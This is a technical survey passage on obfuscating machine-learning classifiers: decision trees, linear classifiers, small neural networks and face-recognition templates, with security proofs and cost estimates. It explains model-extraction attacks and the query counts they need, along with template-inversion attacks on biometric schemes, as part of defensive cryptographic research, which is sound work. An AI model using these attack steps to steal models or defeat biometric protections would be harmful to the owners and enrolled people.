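The example tree would be easy to break even with larger numbers. It accepts (0, 15) whatever its thresholds are, because 0 satisfies every "at most" test and 15, the largest possible value, satisfies every "more than" test that can be satisfied. A path that tests each feature only once always accepts some corner of the input space, and with two features there are only four corners to try. To be evasive, a tree has to bound features from both sides, which takes two comparisons per feature, and the resulting box has to be small and hard to locate.

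Banerjee quantifies this for boxes whose lower ends are uniformly random. If no interval contains more than w numbers, the box contains at most w^n of the 2^(ℓn) possible inputs, so a fixed input is in it with probability at most (w/2^ℓ)^n. With four 64-bit features, this bound is 2^−128 or less only if w is at most 2^32, about one part in four billion of each feature's range. For other distributions, the best single guess must have a negligible chance of landing in the box. If a tree has several boxes that overlap, for example, an attacker can aim for the overlap.

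Banerjee's example parameters combine four features with a depth of five, but bounding four features on both sides takes eight comparisons, and five can bound at most two. An attacker can set the other two features to extreme values, and with intervals of the maximum width the chance of a hit rises from 2^−128 to about 2^−64. A deeper tree would fix this, and it would not enlarge the program if there is only one accepting path.

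Trees trained on ordinary data are very unlikely to qualify. If a disease affects one patient in a thousand and the clinic's tree detects it reasonably well, someone with a few thousand patient records will find one that the tree accepts. Everyday measurements are also too coarse. Body temperatures between 30 and 45 degrees, recorded to one decimal place, have about 150 possible values, or slightly more than seven bits. Four such features have only about half a billion combinations, however the owner chooses the thresholds.

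Banerjee accepts that queries are enough to reconstruct almost all decision trees, and concludes that no method can keep a non-evasive tree private. That goes a little too far, because a tree might contain some rules that anyone can discover and one narrow box that nobody can find, and an obfuscator could publish the rules and hide the box. But the theorem doesn't cover the medical example that motivates the work. The scheme is better suited to software patches like those discussed earlier, if a bug occurs only when several large numbers in a file fall within narrow ranges.

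### What the proof covers, and what the program costs

The security proof extends the random oracle proof for hashed passwords. When the attacker submits a combination to H′, the simulator finds the prefixes that produced it in its record of earlier hash queries, pads them with zeros to form a complete input, and tries that input on its sealed box. If the box accepts, the simulator finds the edges of the accepted region by binary search, computes the genuine list entries, and makes its answers consistent with the random strings it gave the attacker in place of the program.

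The binary search finds only the region around the accepted input, so Banerjee proves the theorem for trees with a single accepting path. A user who has an accepted input can run the same search. With four 64-bit features, about 512 further runs of the classifier reveal the whole region.

The list grows exponentially with the number of features. With 64-bit features, 512-bit hashes and one accepting path, Banerjee's formula gives 126² entries for two features, about one megabyte, and 126⁴ entries for four features, about 16 gigabytes. A fifth feature would bring the total to two terabytes. A user may have to try 4,225 combinations for two features and 17.9 million for four, which takes just under two seconds at ten million hashes a second. Attackers can do less work per guess by guessing a combination of prefixes directly and hashing it once. Banerjee notes that most evasive trees need far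 fewer entries than the formula allows, so an owner willing to reveal a tighter bound can publish a smaller program.

Banerjee also designed a lighter version for the small computers that control pumps and valves in factories and waterworks. A saboteur who copies a controller's program can read its set points, such as the highest permitted chlorine level in a water tank. In this version, a trusted device sits between the sensors and the controller. To hide the test x ≤ s, where x is a sensor reading and s is a set point, the engineer picks a power of two, 2^q, larger than s, and gives the device q and r = 2^q − 1 − s. The device adds r to each reading, drops the last q bits, and sends a hash of the rest to the controller. If x ≤ s, the sum is less than 2^q, so only zeros remain and the hash matches the one stored in the controller.

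For example, with s = 10 and q = 4, r is 5. A reading of 8 becomes 13, which is below 16, so it passes, while a reading of 12 becomes 17 and fails.

The stored value is always the hash of a string of zeros. Anyone can find q by trying different lengths, which shows that s is less than 2^q. The exact value of s stays hidden because r is in the device. The hash does almost nothing to hide it.

Banerjee ran two such programs with 16-bit readings on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The average control cycle rose from 13.7 to 16.5 milliseconds in a water-supply program with two comparisons, and from 17.5 to 20.0 milliseconds in a steam-boiler program with seven. Some industrial machinery tolerates a delay of at most one millisecond.

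### Sharing a key with whoever supplies the inputs

The controller is safer than an ordinary obfuscated program because a saboteur who copies its code cannot produce inputs for it. Di Crescenzo, Bahler and McIntosh (2020), in *Encrypted-Input Program Obfuscation*, had already turned this idea into a general definition. The program works only on encrypted inputs, and the party that obfuscates it shares a secret key with the party that encrypts the inputs. The intended applications are cloud programs that process sensor readings, for instance from electricity grids.

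The work followed *Intrusion-Resilient Classifier Approximation* (Di Crescenzo, Bahler and colleagues, 2018), which approximated classifiers by wildcard patterns so that an existing conjunction obfuscator could protect their parameters from an intruder. However, an intruder with one accepted image could still recover the pattern through queries, as with the digit recogniser described earlier.

A shared key removes that option. Suppose the owner of the small tree above replaces H with a function that nobody can compute without the key. The cameras or sensors that have the key send the transformed prefixes of each reading, and the server combines them and checks the list as before. The tree is far from evasive, since it accepts 30 of the 256 possible inputs, but an intruder on the server cannot test a guess such as (0, 15) without the key needed to compute its transformed prefixes. This simple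 version would still reveal when two readings share a prefix.

In 2020 Di Crescenzo and colleagues used garbled circuits, a technique from the 1980s, to show that the model can protect any circuit of polynomial size. The owner assigns two random labels to every wire, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, the owner encrypts the correct output label under each of the four possible pairs of input labels and shuffles the four ciphertexts. The encryptor sends the labels for the input's bits. The server can then decrypt one ciphertext per gate until it reaches the output, without learning what the labels mean or what the gates do.

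A basic garbled circuit is secure for only one input. A server that receives the labels for inputs 00 and 11 can mix them to evaluate 01 and 10 as well. A classifier that handles a stream of images therefore needs a new garbled circuit for each image, or a different method. For range tests and decision trees, the 2020 paper gives special-purpose obfuscators that add only a small constant overhead to the unprotected program.

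The result for all circuits is consistent with the theorem that no obfuscator achieves VBB for every program. The theorem's proof feeds the code of one obfuscated program into another. Here an attacker cannot do that without the key, because the second program accepts only encrypted inputs.

### An image classifier protected by ordinary encryption

In *Encrypted-Input Obfuscation of Image Classifiers*, Di Crescenzo, Bahler and colleagues (2021) designed an image classifier and an encrypted-input obfuscator for it. They prove that the obfuscated classifier resists both attackers who read its code and attackers who only observe its inputs and outputs. The proof assumes only the existence of secure symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. This is one of the weakest assumptions in cryptography, and most of the obfuscators in the previous sections need much stronger ones,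 such as LWE or an idealised group.

Di Crescenzo and colleagues had to choose a classifier that they could protect efficiently. No efficient obfuscator is known for the k-nearest-neighbour method, a natural benchmark that compares a new image with all the stored training images and takes a vote among the k most similar. They found their classifier "not much worse" than such methods and significantly better than random guessing. Beating random guessing is a low bar, so the case for the classifier depends mainly on how close it comes to the stronger methods in a given application.

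Under this model, obfuscation loses one of its main attractions, that anyone can run the program. The clinic's patients could not use an encrypted-input tree on their own data unless the clinic gave them the key or encrypted the data for them. With the key, they could query the tree as often as they liked. The model better suits a company that owns the cameras and the classifier but rents the server that runs the classifier.

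It also shifts the attack to the device that holds the key. Someone who steals a camera and extracts its key can query the classifier again, and may be able to do more. In the keyed version of the small tree, the thief could try all 900 combinations of prefixes and learn both intervals.

### Asking the owner for a token

In token-based obfuscation, which Shafi Goldwasser and others proposed in 2013, the user holds the obfuscated program and chooses the inputs, but must ask the owner for a token for each one. The program gives an answer only for inputs with a token.

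In *Implementing Token-Based Obfuscation under (Ring) LWE* (2018), Chen, Genise and colleagues implemented a variant of token-based obfuscation for linear functions, conjunctions and branching programs. They call it "query-revealing" because it does not keep the inputs secret. Their branching programs read each input bit once. Unlike those in the compute-and-compare construction, these programs do not have to permute the states at every step, which makes them more expressive and, for large programs, more efficient. They ran about a hundred times faster than the branching programs that Shai Halevi and colleagues implemented in 2017.

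For conjunctions, the token-based version was about ten times faster than the program of Cousins and colleagues, but anyone can run the slower program without asking for permission. Chen and colleagues also used a token-protected linear function to classify an ovarian cancer data set.

Tokens let the owner limit the number of queries, which matters for linear functions because a modest number of answers can be enough to reconstruct the function. The limit has to hold across all users, or several of them could pool their answers. An owner who handles every request could instead compute and return the answer, keeping the program private without any obfuscation. Evaluating a linear function takes very little work, so tokens are more useful for programs that need a lot of computation, or when the owner can issue tokens in advance and then go offline.

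## Linear classifiers

A linear classifier, or halfspace, multiplies each coordinate of its input by a weight, adds up the results, and accepts if the total reaches a threshold T:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_dx_d ≥ T.

Lowd and Meek (2005) note in *Adversarial Learning* that many spam filters are linear classifiers. Such a filter might represent a message with one coordinate per word, equal to 1 if the word appears and 0 otherwise, and flag the message as spam if the weighted sum of the coordinates is high enough.

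Whether obfuscation can hide a halfspace depends on the halfspace. Some are password checks, which obfuscators can hide. Anyone can work out the weights of most trained classifiers by running them. Between these cases are halfspaces that accept almost no inputs and have weights of many different sizes, and nobody has proved much about them.

### Passwords, patterns and Hamming balls

Take a secret n-bit string a and an input x, and write every 1 as +1 and every 0 as −1. Then x is within Hamming distance r of a exactly when the inner product ⟨a, x⟩ is at least n − 2r. The proof takes three lines:

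1. The product aᵢxᵢ is +1 where the strings agree and −1 where they differ.
2. If they differ in h places, the products add up to (n − h) − h = n − 2h.
3. This total is at least n − 2r exactly when h is at most r.

For example, the eight-bit secret 10010110 and the input 11010010 differ in two places, so their inner product is 6 − 2 = 4. A program that tolerates two errors has the threshold 8 − 4 = 4 and accepts the input. A third error would lower the inner product to 2, so the program would reject the input.

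When r = 0, the threshold is n and the halfspace is a password check. A weight of zero makes a position a wildcard. The pattern 1★0 has weights 1, 0 and −1 and threshold 2, the number of fixed positions. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) also represents conjunctions as linear classifiers. The obfuscators for passwords, wildcard patterns and approximate matches are therefore obfuscators for halfspaces.

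In all three cases, the non-zero weights have the same size, but this is not essential. The "big subset" test of Beullens and Wee accepts a selection of at least t items if they all belong to a secret set. It becomes a halfspace if each item in the secret set has weight 1 and each of the others has weight −n, where n is the number of items, because one item outside the set then outweighs all the items in it. The small-superset test of Galbraith and Li has a similar form, with a large weight for each required item and −1 for each of the others. Neither paper presents its test as a halfspace, but Beullens and Wee's theorem gives worst-case VBB for one family of halfspaces with unequal weights.

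### Finding the weights of a trained classifier

A trained classifier usually accepts a sizeable share of realistic inputs, so an attacker can easily find one input it accepts and one it rejects. Lowd and Meek show how to recover all the weights starting from these two inputs, if the coordinates can take any real value.

The attacker changes the accepted input into the rejected one, one coordinate at a time, until the answer changes. The coordinate that caused the change must have a non-zero weight. The attacker repeatedly halves the interval between its old and new values to find a point almost exactly on the boundary, where the total equals T. The attacker then moves the point a known distance away from the boundary along this coordinate and measures how far each of the other coordinates has to move to bring it back.

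Suppose the classifier accepts when 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 12 and the attacker has found the boundary point (2, 3). The attacker raises x₁ by 1, which adds 3 to the total, then lowers x₂ and sees the answer change after 1.5 units. The second weight must therefore be 1/1.5, or two thirds, of the first. With the first weight set to 1, the boundary point gives the threshold: 2 + (2/3) · 3 = 4. The recovered rule, x₁ + (2/3)x₂ ≥ 4, is the original divided by 3. Queries can't reveal the scale because it doesn't affect the answers.

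A linear classifier for images of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 weights, so the attack needs 784 boundary points, one to start from and one for each of the other 783 coordinates. Finding each point takes 30 queries, each of which halves the search interval, leaving about a billionth of its original length. The attack therefore takes about 23,500 queries, plus at most 784 to find the first useful coordinate. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker makes the first move small enough to leave room for the other moves.

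In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tried this attack on linear models they trained on several data sets. It took about 2,050 queries on average and at most 5,650. They also trained a copy of each model in several rounds, each time querying inputs that the copy classified with the least confidence. After 827 queries on average, the copy matched the original on more than 99 per cent of the inputs they tested.

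Many online services also reported a confidence value, which made the attack much easier. In logistic regression, a common type of linear classifier, a confidence of c means that ln(c/(1 − c)) equals the weighted sum plus a constant. Each query therefore gives a linear equation, and 785 equations determine 784 weights and the constant. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a model that recognises ten digits from Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, this cost seven cents. The 23,500-query attack on labels alone would have cost less than $2.50. Someone who holds an obfuscated classifier pays nothing and faces no limit on queries. (Label-only attacks now also work on some trained networks with several hidden layers, as Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, demonstrated;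 the next section takes up such networks.)

### Classifiers that rarely accept

If a classifier accepts only a fraction p of all inputs, an attacker who picks inputs at random needs about 1/p attempts to find an accepted one. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, give an efficient algorithm that needs about

min(1/p, 1/ε) + d

queries to learn a halfspace in d dimensions to within error ε, apart from factors that grow with the logarithm of 1/ε. They assume that inputs follow a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, and their algorithm tolerates some wrong labels at the price of a larger error. The first term is the cost of finding examples from the rarer class. An attacker who already has a few such examples, perhaps from a public data set, avoids most of that cost.

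The algorithm has to be able to construct its own inputs. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a learner who can only request labels for points in an existing random collection needs roughly d/ε labels, unless the collection is exponentially large. This limit does not apply to an attacker who has a published program, because the attacker can run it on any input.

Diakonikolas and colleagues observe that when the labels contain no errors, a learner can find the rare class quickly by querying points extremely far from the origin. For almost any direction v, the weighted sum is positive on one side of the origin and negative on the other, so the classifier accepts a large enough multiple of either v or −v, however high the threshold. A halfspace on unbounded real inputs is therefore never evasive.

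For real-valued inputs, VBB is therefore easy to achieve but does not protect the weights. Lowd and Meek show that their search can find the weights exactly if the attacker knows how many digits the owner used to write them. Under that condition, these halfspaces are learnable, like the secret threshold in the opening section, so an obfuscator can satisfy VBB by publishing the weights.

### What whole numbers and bits change

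Real images store each pixel as a whole number, often from 0 to 255, so a search along one pixel ends with two neighbouring values that the classifier labels differently. The attacker learns an inequality instead of an equation, and several sets of weights may satisfy all the inequalities.

A few well-chosen points can still determine every answer a linear classifier gives. *On the number of irreducible points in polyhedra* (2013) gives the example 5x₁ + 9x₂ ≤ 103, where both coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to 19. The left side equals 103 at (17, 2) and (8, 7), which satisfy the inequality, and 104 at (19, 1) and (1, 11), which do not. Any linear rule that classifies these four points correctly also classifies the other 396 correctly.

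In many dimensions, an exact copy can require a very large number of points. *Learning Boolean Halfspaces with Small Weights from Membership Queries* (Abasi, Abdi and Bshouty, 2014) cites a lower bound for coordinates with k possible values. For a fixed number of dimensions n, the bound grows in proportion to (log k)^(n−2).

For inputs made of bits, the number of queries needed to learn a halfspace exactly depends heavily on the signs of the weights. Abasi and colleagues cite a proof that learning every halfspace with weights −1, 0 and 1 takes nearly 2^n queries, as expected for a class that includes all password checks. If the weights are whole numbers from 0 to t, they need only n^(O(t)) queries, which is polynomial for any fixed t. With no negative weights, the all-ones input always has the highest total, so the learner knows from the start that it is accepted if any input is.

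Queries can fail to reveal part of a linear classifier, even one that accepts half of all bit strings. Lowd and Meek prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given feature ever affects the answer. They construct a classifier whose features have whole-number weights, except for one extra feature with a weight between 0 and 1. The classifier accepts if the total exceeds a whole-number target t. The extra feature matters only if some of the whole numbers add up to exactly t, and finding such numbers is the subset-sum problem, which is hard. For example, with the weights 3, 5 and 9 and the target 8, the extra feature matters when the first two features are on and the third is off, but with the target 7 it never matters.

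The argument that VBB is trivial does not apply to such a classifier, because an obfuscator must preserve the program's answers, while the learner may get a few inputs wrong. However, an approximate copy can be enough for an attacker. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* explains that linear programming can find a halfspace that fits any set of labelled examples. By a standard theorem of learning theory, the number of random examples needed to produce a copy that errs on a fraction ε of inputs is roughly proportional to n/ε. A spammer needs even less than an approximate copy. Lowd and Meek show how to find a message that passes a filter with at most twice the minimum number of changed words, without learning all the weights.

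Rounding the weights makes real-valued attacks easier. If all the weights are whole numbers between −127 and 127, two different ratios between them differ by at least 1/16,002. An attacker who measures a ratio to within half that distance can round it to the exact value. Many machine-learning systems round weights to eight bits to save memory, which leaves the attacker a short list of possible answers.

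### A test for zero does not give the sign

The hyperplane obfuscator computes a hidden weighted sum, as a linear classifier does, but it doesn't reveal the sum's sign, which the classifier's output depends on. Canetti and colleagues publish one group element g^(wᵢ) for each weight, and users combine them into g^⟨w, x⟩ to test whether the sum is zero modulo a large prime p. The owner can include a classifier's threshold as one more weight, so that the classifier only has to distinguish positive sums from negative ones. But numbers modulo p have no sign. The number −5 is the same as p − 5, and a user who sees g^5 and g^(−5) can't tell which exponent the owner would call positive.

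If the weights and pixels were small whole numbers and the owner published g, a user could recover the sum of the weighted pixels, ⟨w, x⟩, by comparing g^⟨w, x⟩ with powers of g. For 784 weights between −127 and 127 and pixels from 0 to 255, the sum lies between about −25.4 million and 25.4 million. A standard method that splits the search into two shorter ones takes about 14,000 steps. Canetti and colleagues normally keep g secret, but fixing the first coordinate of the secret vector at 1 reveals it.

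Publishing g would make the classifier work but also expose the weights. Anyone could compute the 255 powers of g from g^(−127) to g^127 and look up each published value in that list. A larger group or larger weights would not help. If honest users can find the sum for any input by searching, an attacker can run the same search on an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, whose sum is one of the weights.

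Withholding g does not protect small weights either, because an attacker can find their ratios by trial, as with the prime 11 in the hyperplane section. An input with s in the first position, −r in the second and zeros elsewhere lies on the hyperplane exactly when sw₁ = rw₂. In the earlier example modulo 23, the hidden vector (3, 5, 4) gave the published values 8, 9 and 16. Both 8⁵ and 9³ leave remainder 16, which is consistent with the ratio 3 : 5. (In such a small group, some wrong ratios also pass the test, but in a 256-bit group, only the correct one does.)

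For non-zero weights between −127 and 127, there are at most 127 · 254 = 32,258 pairs (r, s) to try. Comparing the first weight with each of the other 783 takes at most about 25 million tests and gives all the weights up to a common factor. This calculation and the preceding argument about g follow directly from the construction but do not come from Canetti and colleagues, who consider arbitrary numbers modulo p. An attacker who holds the code can reduce the work to about 100,000 steps by listing the powers of the first published value and looking up powers of the others in that list.

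None of this contradicts the hyperplane theorem, because someone with a sealed box that tests hyperplane membership could submit the same 25 million inputs. The original class was evasive because its secrets were large random numbers modulo p, so any such ratio test succeeded with probability about 1/p. With random non-zero 8-bit weights, the input (1, −1, 0, …, 0) succeeds with probability 1/254.

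A real classifier may be more restrictive about its inputs, and then the obfuscated code reveals more than black-box access to the original program would. Suppose the hyperplane obfuscator were used to hide a 256-bit string, with its bits encoded as weights of +1 and −1. Two published values would be equal exactly when the corresponding bits were equal, so anyone with the code could recover the string up to swapping all its zeros and ones. An attacker with only black-box access to a program that accepted only bit strings within distance 32 of the secret would need about 2^120 guesses to learn the same thing.

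### High thresholds and general weights

The remaining halfspaces take bits as inputs, have weights of many sizes, and accept only if nearly all the important features have the right values. Their thresholds are so high that random inputs almost never reach them. No source discussed here settles whether these halfspaces can be obfuscated in general. Where the following argument goes beyond a named result, it is an inference from that result, not a published theorem.

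The first step is to rewrite the test. Again write bits as +1 and −1, let aᵢ be the sign of wᵢ, and let W be the sum of the weights' sizes, |w₁| + … + |w_n|. The input a scores W, the highest possible total. Changing its i-th coordinate costs 2|wᵢ|. The classifier therefore accepts x exactly when

the sum of |wᵢ| over all positions where x differs from a is at most (W − T)/2.

Every halfspace on bit strings is thus a Hamming ball in which some errors count for more than others. For example, the weights 3, −1 and 2 with the threshold 4 give a ball around 101 with an error allowance of 1. Errors in the three features count for 3, 1 and 2 respectively, so only the second feature can differ from 101, and the program accepts only 101 and 111.

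If the signs are independent coin tosses, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on random sums, shows that a fixed input is accepted with probability at most exp(−T²/(2(w₁² + … + w_n²))). For 784 weights with sizes spread evenly from 1 to 127 and a threshold T of half the maximum total, the bound is about 2^−106. Such a halfspace can therefore be evasive even though it tolerates errors that make up a quarter of the total weight.

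The signs of the weights in a trained classifier are far from random. Anyone can guess that the word "lottery" counts towards spam, and an input that sets each feature in its obvious direction will probably score close to the maximum. As with the clinic's decision tree, anyone with realistic examples can usually find one that the classifier accepts. A halfspace with an unpredictable centre is more likely to come from a biometric template or a deliberately chosen secret than from ordinary training.

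For these halfspaces, compute-and-compare obfuscation can hide both the centre and the sizes of the weights, provided the error allowance is small. As in the approximate-match test, the hidden function f corrects the input with a sketch of a. It also contains the weights' sizes and outputs the corrected string only if the errors' total weight is within the allowance. The target is a. The theorem of Wichs and Zirdelis applies under LWE if a remains unpredictable to someone who knows the sketch and the sizes.

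For example, suppose a consists of 784 random bits, the weights have sizes between 50 and 100, and the allowance is 2,000. An accepted input then has at most 40 errors. A BCH code can correct 40 errors in a string of this length with a sketch of at most 400 bits, so a keeps at least 384 bits of min-entropy. That is more than enough for the theorem, but general compute-and-compare programs are so large that this one would be impractical.

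The method fails when the weights vary widely and the allowance is large. In the earlier example with sizes from 1 to 127, an input can be wrong on about half of the features, mostly the lightest ones, and still be accepted. An ordinary code cannot correct that many errors, so a solution would need a code that protects the heavier features more while leaving enough of *a* unpredictable.

If only the centre has to be secret, the product-of-primes scheme for Hamming distance is a more compact option. Its decoder works whenever the product of the primes at the wrong positions is less than q/2, so the owner could assign larger primes to heavier features. With primes just below 2^20 for minor features and just below 2^40 for major ones, a modulus q of about 1,282 bits would allow 64 minor errors, 32 major ones, or a mixture such as 40 minor and 12 major. The program would check the exact total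 after decoding. But the primes are public and would reveal which features matter most, and the security of the scheme with such unequal primes would need separate analysis.

Group-based schemes do not yet fill the gap. Beullens and Wee list simple obfuscators for tests beyond big subset as an open problem. Evasiveness alone does not guarantee an obfuscator, since Barak and colleagues also proved impossibility results for evasive functions. But those results do not specifically concern halfspaces. The contrived programs in the 2001 impossibility theorem need several layers of threshold gates, while a halfspace is a single gate.

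Face recognition is a real-valued version of the problem. Many systems represent a face as a point on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 and accept a new reading if the angle between the two points is small enough. The inner product of two such points is the cosine of the angle, so the test is a halfspace with arbitrary real weights and a high threshold. Restricting inputs to the sphere also prevents queries at points far from the origin. *Hypersphere Secure Sketch Revisited* (2024) examines IronMask, a scheme that protects such templates with a hash and an error-correcting code whose codewords are points on the sphere. IronMask uses rotations and reflections where a scheme for bit strings would use XOR. The paper presents an attack based on linear regression that applies when someone enrols the same face more than once.

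## Small neural networks and parts of larger models

A neural network passes its input through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, as a linear classifier does, and applies a simple function to the result. The most common function, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Engineers often quantise a network, which means rounding its weights to a few bits. A quantised network is an ordinary circuit, so it can be the function f in a compute-and-compare program, which accepts x when f(x) equals a hidden value y.

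By the LWE theorem described earlier, the obfuscated code then hides every weight and how the neurons are connected. It reveals only the network's size and the lengths of its input and output. But the theorem applies only if y is unpredictable, so the program must return nothing to anyone who cannot guess y. This restriction does not suit most networks, which are useful because they give informative answers to everyone.

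### Why labels and exact codes fail

Suppose an image classifier chooses among 1,000 labels, and its owner hides the label "heron" as y. The hidden label carries at most 10 bits, so an attacker can find it by trying one picture of each kind of object until the program accepts. He can then study the program as an ordinary heron detector, using as many pictures as he likes.

The owner could compare a longer output instead. The layer before the labels might produce 512 numbers of eight bits each, or 4,096 bits. But a second photograph of the same bird changes many of these numbers slightly, and an exact comparison fails if a single bit differs. Even if the program compared only 128 bits, and each independently had a 0.9 probability of staying the same, all 128 would match for about one photograph in 700,000. Only an exact copy of the original image file would reliably pass, and a hash of the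 file could test for that without a network.

A workable version has to correct errors before it compares. Wichs and Zirdelis do this in their private sketches, and a network can go in front:

1. The network turns a picture into a code of 1,023 bits.
2. A stored sketch of the reference picture's code corrects up to 60 wrong bits.
3. A randomly chosen hash function shortens the corrected code to 128 bits.
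4. The program compares the hash with y, the hash of the reference code, and releases a message if they match.

The first three steps form f, so the obfuscation hides the network, the sketch and the hash function.

The reference code needs a lot of entropy. A standard BCH sketch for 60 errors can reduce that entropy by up to 600 bits. If the code has 800 bits of min-entropy, at least 200 remain, enough to make a 128-bit hash look uniformly random. Nobody has measured close to 800 bits in a face, though a photograph of a random speckle pattern might have that much. The code must also keep this entropy when the attacker knows the network. If the reference picture comes from a public collection of ten million, its code has at most about 23 bits of entropy, and an attacker can run the program on the whole collection.

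### A size estimate

The general construction encrypts f and obfuscates only the tester for the encrypted result. The following estimate uses the formulas of Wichs and Zirdelis with all unspecified constants set to 1. It assumes that the tester reads each encrypted bit only once, although decryption and the pseudorandom generator would require many more steps.

| Quantity | Value | How it arises |
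|---|---|---|
| Network | 115,648 weights of 8 bits | 784 inputs, 64 hidden neurons, 1,023 outputs |
| Steps L | 768,000 | 128 result bits, each encrypted as 600 ten-bit numbers |
| States per step | 5 | Barrington's conversion |
| Length of the modulus q | 84 million bits | L · log₂(4mβ) |
| Rows n | 3.4 billion | 40 per bit of q, as in the earlier two-step example |
| Columns m | 1.4 · 10^18 | 5 · n · log₂ q |
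| Bound β on matrix entries | 1.5 · 10^14, about 6 bytes | 5 · n · √(log₂ q) |
| One encoding | 1.2 · 10^37 bytes | m² entries |
| Length of the stretched target | 4 · 10^35 bits | n · m · log₂ q |
| Number of encodings | 6 · 10^41 | 2 per step for each target bit |

The total is about 7 · 10^78 bytes. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

The network contributes almost nothing to this total. The tester's size depends on the length of the encrypted result, so a network with a billion times as many weights would need a tester of the same size. Skipping the encryption and encoding the small network directly would increase the total. With one bit per pixel, a neuron that depends on 784 inputs needs at least ten levels of two-input gates, and combining 64 neurons needs six more. Barrington's conversion turns 16 levels into as many as three trillion steps.

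Better engineering could reduce the overhead by many orders of magnitude, but existing implementations obfuscate much simpler programs. In *Implementing BP-Obfuscation Using Graph-Induced Encoding*, Halevi, Halevi and colleagues (2017) built a general obfuscator from similar encodings. To make it feasible, they left out the factors that stop attackers from mixing parts of different inputs. As a result, their programs can read each input bit only once, whereas a fully connected network uses every pixel in every neuron of its first layer.

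*SLIP-SEC* (2025) rejects obfuscation for protecting models as impractical, citing an estimate of 11.6 gigabytes and 77 seconds per evaluation for an AND of 32 bits. Cousins and colleagues had already done better for patterns of the same length, but obfuscating a neural network is much further from practical than obfuscating such small programs. *SLIP-SEC* instead splits the weight matrices between a trusted machine and an untrusted one, which have to cooperate on every input.

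### A simpler tester, and what a match gives away

*Lockable Obfuscation from Circularly Insecure Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Kluczniak) proposes a simpler way to test the result. It uses a homomorphic encryption scheme with an unusual weakness that lets anyone recognise an encryption of the scheme's own secret key. The obfuscator encrypts the network under this scheme. It also encrypts the secret key with an ordinary cipher, using y as the password, and then encrypts that ciphertext under the homomorphic scheme.

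A user computes an encryption of f(x) and uses it, still encrypted, as the password for the locked key. If f(x) = y, the result is a recognisable encryption of the secret key. Otherwise it is an encryption of something else. To release a message, the user multiplies the encrypted key by each encrypted message bit. The product is a recognisable encryption of the key if the bit is 1, and an encryption of zero if the bit is 0.

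The secret key is a string of bits, so a user who has found a match may be able to read it in the same way and then decrypt all the network's weights. This does not contradict the security theorem, which covers only users who cannot guess y. But if a company gives such a program to customers who are supposed to find matches, they may be able to recover the network.

Kluczniak leaves concrete versions to future work, so there is no size to compare with the estimate above. Earlier researchers designed recognisers only for freshly encrypted keys, but this one must work after a long computation on encrypted data.

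### Face templates behind a public network

Obfuscation has much less overhead if the network is public and only a stored template has to be secret. Face-recognition networks compute an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for two photographs of the same person. The user can run the network without obfuscation, and only the comparison with the stored template needs protection.

Unprotected embeddings are dangerous to store. In *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025) consider a thief who copies everything a face-recognition system has saved. Their attack, PIPE, trains an image generator on public photographs to turn stored data back into faces. When the embeddings were unprotected, the system accepted the generated face as the right person at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

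They then attacked Facial-FE, an earlier protection scheme that rounds an embedding to the nearest point of a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions. The scheme publishes the offset from the embedding to that point and stores a hash of the embedding. In one dimension, with a grid of multiples of 10, the embedding 37 rounds to 40, and the published offset of 3 reveals that the embedding ends in 7. Choosing a random grid point instead doesn't help, because the offset to 120, for example, is 83, which also ends in 3. PIPE produced matching faces from such offsets in 61 to over 99 per cent of cases, depending on the lattice and the set of photographs.

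Prabhakar and colleagues designed a replacement, Snapper-FE, that publishes no offset. It splits the embedding into 21 blocks of 24 numbers, rounds each block to a lattice point, and stores a hash of each point along with the hash keys. A new photograph passes if at least four blocks match. A check takes 0.9 milliseconds and needs no server, so anyone who has the stored data can run it. Snapper-FE accepted 3.6 to 4.0 per cent of PIPE's pictures and 4.1 to 4.4 per cent of photographs of random strangers.

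The stored hashes therefore did not help the attack, but guessing easily defeats a scheme that accepts one stranger in 25. A majority vote over several photographs lowered the false acceptance rate only to just under 2 per cent, or about one stranger in 50.

The security theorem for Snapper-FE requires no computational assumption or random oracle. Under the theorem, the hashes look random even to an attacker with unlimited computing power, if every block has enough min-entropy given the blocks before it. With the implemented 32-bit hashes and an error of 2^−20 per block, each block needs 70 bits of min-entropy.

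The measured error rates show that real faces do not meet this condition. On one collection of celebrity photographs, 4 per cent of pairs of strangers matched in at least four blocks. The average pair therefore matched in at least 0.16 blocks, which means that at least one of the 21 blocks matched in 0.76 per cent of pairs or more. That block has at most about seven bits of min-entropy. An attacker can also search each block separately by hashing the lattice points of known faces, much like breaking a chain of digital lockers one password at a time.

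### Finding one face among 100,000

*Scalable Secure Biometric Authentication without Auxiliary Identifiers* (Bienstock, Escudero and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder task, in which a customer pays by face without giving a name. The system must find the right person in a large database, and a thief who copies the database should learn nothing about anyone's face.

One public network computes 1,024 numbers from a photograph, and a second turns them into 4,096 bits. The system has a fixed list of 250,000 subsets of these bit positions, each with up to 110 positions. At enrolment, it hashes the person's bits at each subset and stores the 250,000 results. At the checkout, it hashes the new photograph's bits in the same way, looks up the results, and identifies a person when enough match.

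The large number of subsets compensates for errors. If 5 per cent of the bits change independently, a 110-bit substring has a 0.35 per cent chance of staying the same, so nearly 900 of the 250,000 hashes still match. If 10 per cent change, only about two hashes match. The hashes take up nine megabytes per person, and searching a database of up to 10,000 people takes less than a second.

The proof treats each stored hash as an obfuscated password check in the random oracle model, using the 2004 result of Lynn and colleagues. The obfuscation is non-interactive, so a thief can test unlimited guesses without contacting anyone, and security depends on how hard the substrings are to guess. Bienstock and colleagues estimate that 110-bit substrings have at least 74.3 bits of min-entropy.

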